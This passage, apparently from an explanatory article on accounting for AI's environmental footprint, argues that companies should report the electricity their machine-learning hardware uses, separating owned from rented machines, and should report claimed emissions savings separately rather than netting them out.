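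Reporting electricity use avoids most of these disputes. A company could report the kilowatt-hours that its machine-learning hardware used in a year, including idle time and cooling, with owned and rented machines on separate lines. It would not have to assign experiments to models or choose a lifetime for its chips. Readers could estimate emissions using a grid average, and anyone adding up several companies' figures could exclude the rented machines. Emissions from making the hardware would need a separate line that states the assumed lifetime.

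Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that the industry would prefer to count the emissions that AI might save elsewhere, for instance by making other businesses more efficient. Such savings may be real, but estimating them means guessing what would have happened without AI. Companies could report them separately instead of subtracting them from the emissions caused by their machines' electricity use.
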